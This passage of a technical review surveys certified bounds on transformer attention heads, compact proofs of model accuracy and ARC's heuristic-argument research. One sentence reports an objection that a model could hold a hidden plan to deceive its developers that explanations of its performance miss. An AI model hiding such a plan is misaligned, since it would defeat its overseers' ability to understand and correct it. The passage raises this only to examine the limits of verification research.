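The three queries can also distinguish between heads. On sequences whose last token repeats the first, head 5 in GPT-2's first layer passed the top-token query in 47% of cases at a radius of 0.001, but passed the other two in at least 90%. At a radius of 0.002, head 10 always passed the evidence query but never passed the entropy query.

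### Deeper layers and GPT-2 medium

Bounds for any layer after the first have to be propagated through all the earlier layers. Doing this one layer at a time fails quickly, and it certified nothing on GPT-2's second layer. Zhang and colleagues instead approximate all the earlier layers at once with a linear function around the input, plus an error term for whatever the linear function misses.

The table shows the results for the top token. The attack column gives the share of queries in which an attack failed to change that token, which is the most that a sound method could certify.

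| Model and layer | Radius | Inputs tested | Certified | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 5 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 5 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 0.001 | 1 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 3 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.001 | 3 | 13.5% | 83.1% |

GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters and 24 layers, and the method took about 45 minutes per input on the second layer alone. The method keeps only the 128 most important of the 8,192 directions in which the input can change, and moves the rest into the error term. Keeping more would tighten the bounds but take longer. In the third layer of GPT-2 small, the method was only slightly better than plain interval bounds, which certified 21.9%.

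### Whether "certified" is the right word

The regions in these experiments contain hardly any actual text, because they consist of small changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. In BERT-tiny, a small language model that Zhang and colleagues also tested, even the two closest tokens differ by 0.03 in some coordinate. A radius of 0.002 is 7% of that distance, so the region contains only the original text. The certificate therefore covers small numerical changes to the embeddings but not the replacement of even one word.

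One experiment on BERT-tiny came closer to a claim about texts by using a region that contained the embeddings of five paraphrases and everything between them. The two heads in the first layer had passed every query over a small box around one sentence. Over the paraphrase region, the pass rate for the top token was 43–57% for one head and 0–57% for the other, depending on the set of paraphrases.

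The results for deeper layers have a more basic problem, because the error term in the linear approximation is an estimate. Zhang and colleagues sample 30 points in the region and multiply the largest deviation they find by a safety factor, but the true maximum may be at a point they didn't sample. They used a similar method for GPT-2's output, where their first safety factor proved too small.

An estimate of the error is safe if it is at least as large as the true error. They argue that soundness is safe because a proven upper bound on the error also exists, and their estimate was never more than 1.33% of that bound in a toy transformer. But being far below the bound doesn't show that the estimate is large enough, and if anything makes it less likely. Using the proven bound would make the certificates sound, but the error term would be at least 75 times larger, so probably few certificates,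 if any, would remain.

Some of the published numbers also contradict each other. In the first layer of GPT-2, the method certified the evidence mass in 95.4% of queries at a radius of 0.001, but the attack left it intact in only 89.0%. At a radius of 0.005, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. Each successful attack is a counterexample, so a sound method cannot certify more queries than survive the attack. If both figures at the larger radius are right, at least 40% of the queries were falsely certified. The certified entropy ranges were also narrower than the ranges the attack reached.

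Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack finds changes that disrupt the evidence mass in queries where their method certifies it. That describes a false certificate, although they state elsewhere that all their certified results are sound. They found no unsound verdicts in 450 checks, but those checks covered the models' final outputs, not attention. In the fourth layer of a toy transformer, the certified rate for the top token was 85%, which was also above the attack's ceiling of 80%.

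The top-token results for GPT-2's first layer, including those that separate head 0.10 from heads 0.1 and 0.5, best deserve to be called "certified", because they come from an explicit bound with no sampled term and the attacks do not contradict them. The deeper-layer results are estimates that some attacks have failed to refute. The evidence and entropy results for GPT-2 need an explanation or a correction before anyone relies on them.

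## Using an explanation to shorten a proof of accuracy

The certificates for circuits and attention heads cover small regions around chosen inputs. Gross and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the share of all possible inputs that a model gets right. An explanation of the model makes this proof shorter than one that runs the model on every input.

Their method needs a verifier program V that takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a number satisfying

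V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy(θ)

for all weights and all explanations, including false ones. A program that took the explanation on trust would not qualify, because the explanation could be "this model is always right". The researchers prove once, by hand, that the program always returns a valid bound, and then run it on particular weights. The record of the run completes the proof, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

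A verifier can give a lower bound on a model's accuracy without using an explanation of the model, either by always returning 0 or by running the model on every input. A good explanation should make it possible to write a verifier that is much faster than running every input and still returns a bound close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the tightness of the bound to measure how accurate the explanation is, and the speed of the proof to measure how simple it is.

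### Finding the largest of four numbers

The test model takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies, which were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

The model's output is the sum of the contributions from two paths. One runs directly from the last number to the output and contributes little. The other runs through the attention head, where some matrices determine how much attention each number gets and others determine what the head passes on. Attention rises about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, and the head mostly copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

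The brute-force proof ignores all this and runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences.

The first shortcut uses the split into paths. In the sequence 12, 50, 30, 7, the free places are the two that hold neither the largest number nor the last. The head passes on a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 30 in those places cannot favour a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would alone. If the model is right when both places hold 12 and when both hold 30, it is also right on the mixture. The proof therefore only needs to cover the largest number, the last number and one other, which leaves about 87,000 combinations, each with a few possible counts. The bound is lower than the true accuracy partly because the proof assumes the worst order and doesn't count a sequence as correct if one of its simpler versions fails.

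The second shortcut uses the attention pattern. If the head attended only to the largest number, the right answer would usually lead by at least 7 points. Another number could typically add about 43 points to a wrong answer if it got all the attention. If the largest number is 50, 49 gets 3.4 times less attention, so it could still add about 13 points, more than the 7-point lead, and the proof has to treat it in detail. But 46 gets about 140 times less attention and could add only 0.3 points. The proof can therefore use a single worst-case bound for all numbers up to 46, which leaves pairs of numbers to check instead of triples.

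Further shortcuts simplify the matrices. The main component of the table of attention scores is about 600 times larger than the next, so the table is almost a single pattern. The numbers below are averages over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (run every sequence) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
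| The split into paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the fall in attention below the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also the main pattern in the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also a simplified direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with cheaper bounds on the leftover attention scores | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last three proofs save no computation on a model this small, but the computation needed to handle the simplified parts grows more slowly as the model gets larger.

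How a proof handles worst cases can matter as much as the explanation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number in the sequence. For one value of that number the parts are 10 and −10, and for another they are both 0, so the score is always 0. Adding the lowest value of each part gives −10, which no input produces. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before they take the worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%.

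The second proof also works for longer sequences. Checking by brute force how accurately a model finds the largest of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The proof based on the split into paths took under two minutes and gave an average accuracy bound of 88.4%.

Across the whole table, proofs that use more of the explanation give weaker bounds on accuracy, because each simplification discards some detail. But for a fixed type of proof, a more faithful explanation gives a stronger bound. In the clearest case, differences in how closely the attention scores followed a single pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between models.

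### Structureless errors

No explanation matches a trained network exactly, and what it leaves out often looks like random noise. Gross and colleagues call these differences structureless errors. If nobody knows how the errors combine, the proof has to cover the worst possible combination.

Suppose four 32-by-32 matrices contain only unexplained entries of 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry of their product is the sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, each 0.0001 or −0.0001. If all the terms have the same sign, they add up to about 3.3 in magnitude. If the signs are random, most terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.02 in magnitude. A model that tolerates errors of up to 1 would be safe in practice, but a proof based only on the size of the entries could not show this.

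The attention scores in the test model also come from a product of four matrices. In the copy that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the leftover noise changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, increasing the number by one changes the score by about 7, so the noise is harmless.

Multiplying out the matrices gives 1.85, but the proof is meant to avoid that computation. The best bound without it was 5.67, which is still usable. A faster method, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, gave 97. An error that large could make the head score a number 13 below the largest above the largest itself. A standard quick measure of the matrices' size gave 2,732, far more than the difference in score between 0 and 63.

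Bounds on deeper networks loosen for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why noise does not build up across layers.

### Rearrangements and clock arithmetic

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations. Its networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

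In their explanation, the network represents rearrangements by how they permute a small set of points in space, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. An ideal network of this kind would score each candidate answer only by how it differs from the right one, so a single run gives the right answer's lead for all 14,400 inputs. The verifier builds this ideal network and bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal scores. It counts an input as correct if the lead is larger than the possible deviation.

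The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but the bound was near zero for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the explanation. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

An earlier explanation, in which neurons treat certain groups of rearrangements alike, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its observations were true of every network but left too much unspecified. A low bound may therefore mean only that an explanation is incomplete or was badly translated into a program, while a high bound is strong evidence for the explanation. Experiments that alter parts of the network had seemed to support the earlier explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the explanation could not describe, the results again seemed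 to support it.

The max-of-K model has no ReLU neurons, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with a layer of 512 of them. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had worked out what enters and leaves the ReLU layer, but could confirm what the layer does only by running every input.

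Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a rectangle under a curve. The sum of these areas approximates an integral proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer and k is a frequency the network learned. The integral is largest when c is the right answer.

This explanation gives an error bound without running every input, in time proportional to the number of parameters. For the four frequencies in the main model, the bounds on the relative error ranged from 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3–5%. These figures measure error in the layer's approximation of the integral and do not prove how often the model is right. The bounds are loose because the proof assumes that the curve moves away from the top of every rectangle as steeply as possible and that none of the resulting errors cancel. In reality, areas that are too large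 partly offset areas that are too small, but Yip and colleagues do not know how to account for this with little computation.

### Attempts on larger models

Work on larger models in 2025 and 2026 has used parts of this approach but has not produced a compact proof of a language model's accuracy on ordinary text. *Measuring nonlinear feature interactions* (2025) starts from what a compact proof would need and derives from it a measure of how strongly features inside a network affect one another. The measure helps researchers choose which interactions to study but does not certify anything.

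*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies explanations of GPT-2 one layer at a time. Researchers often read a model's features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features. The paper bounds the autoencoder's largest reconstruction error over a region that contains the activations produced when words in a sentence are replaced by synonyms. At layer 1 the typical bound was below 1, but synonyms can change the model's activations by about that much. The bounds were larger at later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds were not the only cause.

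Training the autoencoder to be easier to verify lowered the certified error at layer 6 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when the wording changed. The regions come from activations observed at each layer, because verifiers cannot yet propagate a region of inputs through the whole model. The results for separate layers therefore don't combine into a guarantee for GPT-2 as a whole.

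Somani verified circuits at GPT-2's scale, but only after removing layer normalisation from the model and replacing attention heads with short programs. On a task about bracket types, the circuit matched the model exactly only if it kept all 144 heads, so the explanation saved no work. A circuit constructed for quotation marks needed only three connections. Both results apply to a limited set of inputs.

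### Replacing the worst case with a default assumption

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of the typical case might avoid the problem of structureless errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is developing such estimates and calls them heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument starts from default assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent, and changes when someone points out a reason to revise them. In the example with four matrices, the default would be that the signs are unrelated, which gives an error of about 0.02 instead of 3.3.

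*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026) illustrates the approach with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40, ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 0.04.

The heuristic estimate assumes that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated. It therefore starts at zero, and the 1,000 scores don't change the estimate for the other numbers. This gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the assumptions are right, the true average is typically around 0.00003 above or below zero, so the heuristic estimate is about a thousand times closer to it than the sample average is.

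ARC conjectures that methods of this kind can always do at least as well as random sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the work, calls this the "matching sampling principle". In the latest result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a ReLU network with random weights without running any inputs through it. They start with the known input distribution and work out the averages and correlations after each layer, along with higher-order terms that describe departures from a bell curve.

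With 256 neurons per layer and equal computation, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method is especially useful for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

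The main drawback is that these estimates come without a guarantee for any particular network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that the error is small on average over networks with random weights, but it can still be large for a given one. Training also changes the weights in ways that the default assumptions may not cover. ARC plans to monitor training and use the structure it finds to correct the estimates, but it acknowledges in its 2026 overview that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. The inputs in the experiments also follow a known formula, unlike the text a chatbot receives.

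Success might not make models easier for people to understand either. According to 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of an ARC post, the explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the model, because an algorithm, not a person, will use them.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also objects that an explanation of why a model performs well may leave out a hidden plan to deceive its developers, because the plan contributes nothing to performance. According to a reply from within ARC, the organisation has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had in 2025. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

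### Can AI write the missing proofs?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ARC's overview, published before the proof, says that the assumption of unrelated scores in the prime-factor example is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

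AI could reduce the work of finding proofs about networks. Gross and colleagues designed 102 proof strategies for one small type of model. Some of these proofs also include information that is hard to find but easy to check, such as how far a number must be below the largest one before its exact value stops mattering. A simple search for these distances takes longer than running the model on every input, but checking the proof only requires confirming that the stated distances work.

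AI may also find shorter versions of known proofs. Five days after Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof, a more than 200 times shorter version appeared, with 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A better search does not help if no short proof exists. The brute-force proof for 20 numbers is easy to find but too long to run. Some true claims about networks probably have no short proof. For example, checking whether an explanation is sufficient is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, the shortest proofs of sufficiency for some explanations grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size.

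This result concerns the hardest networks, so trained networks may still have short proofs, though their structureless errors are a reason to doubt it. If the noise in the weights has no pattern, the only way to prove that it cancels may be to compute its effect in full. In the max-of-K model, this means multiplying four small matrices. In a deep network with nonlinear layers, the effect of the noise depends on the input, and GPT-2 has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs of just four tokens.

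A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of how likely each input is and which answer is right. For max-of-K, every sequence is equally likely and the right answer is the largest number. Nobody has a comparable definition of the questions people ask a chatbot or of what counts as a good answer. Researchers can prove a model's accuracy on a fixed list of questions with known answers by running it on the list, but that proof needs no explanation and does not cover any other question.
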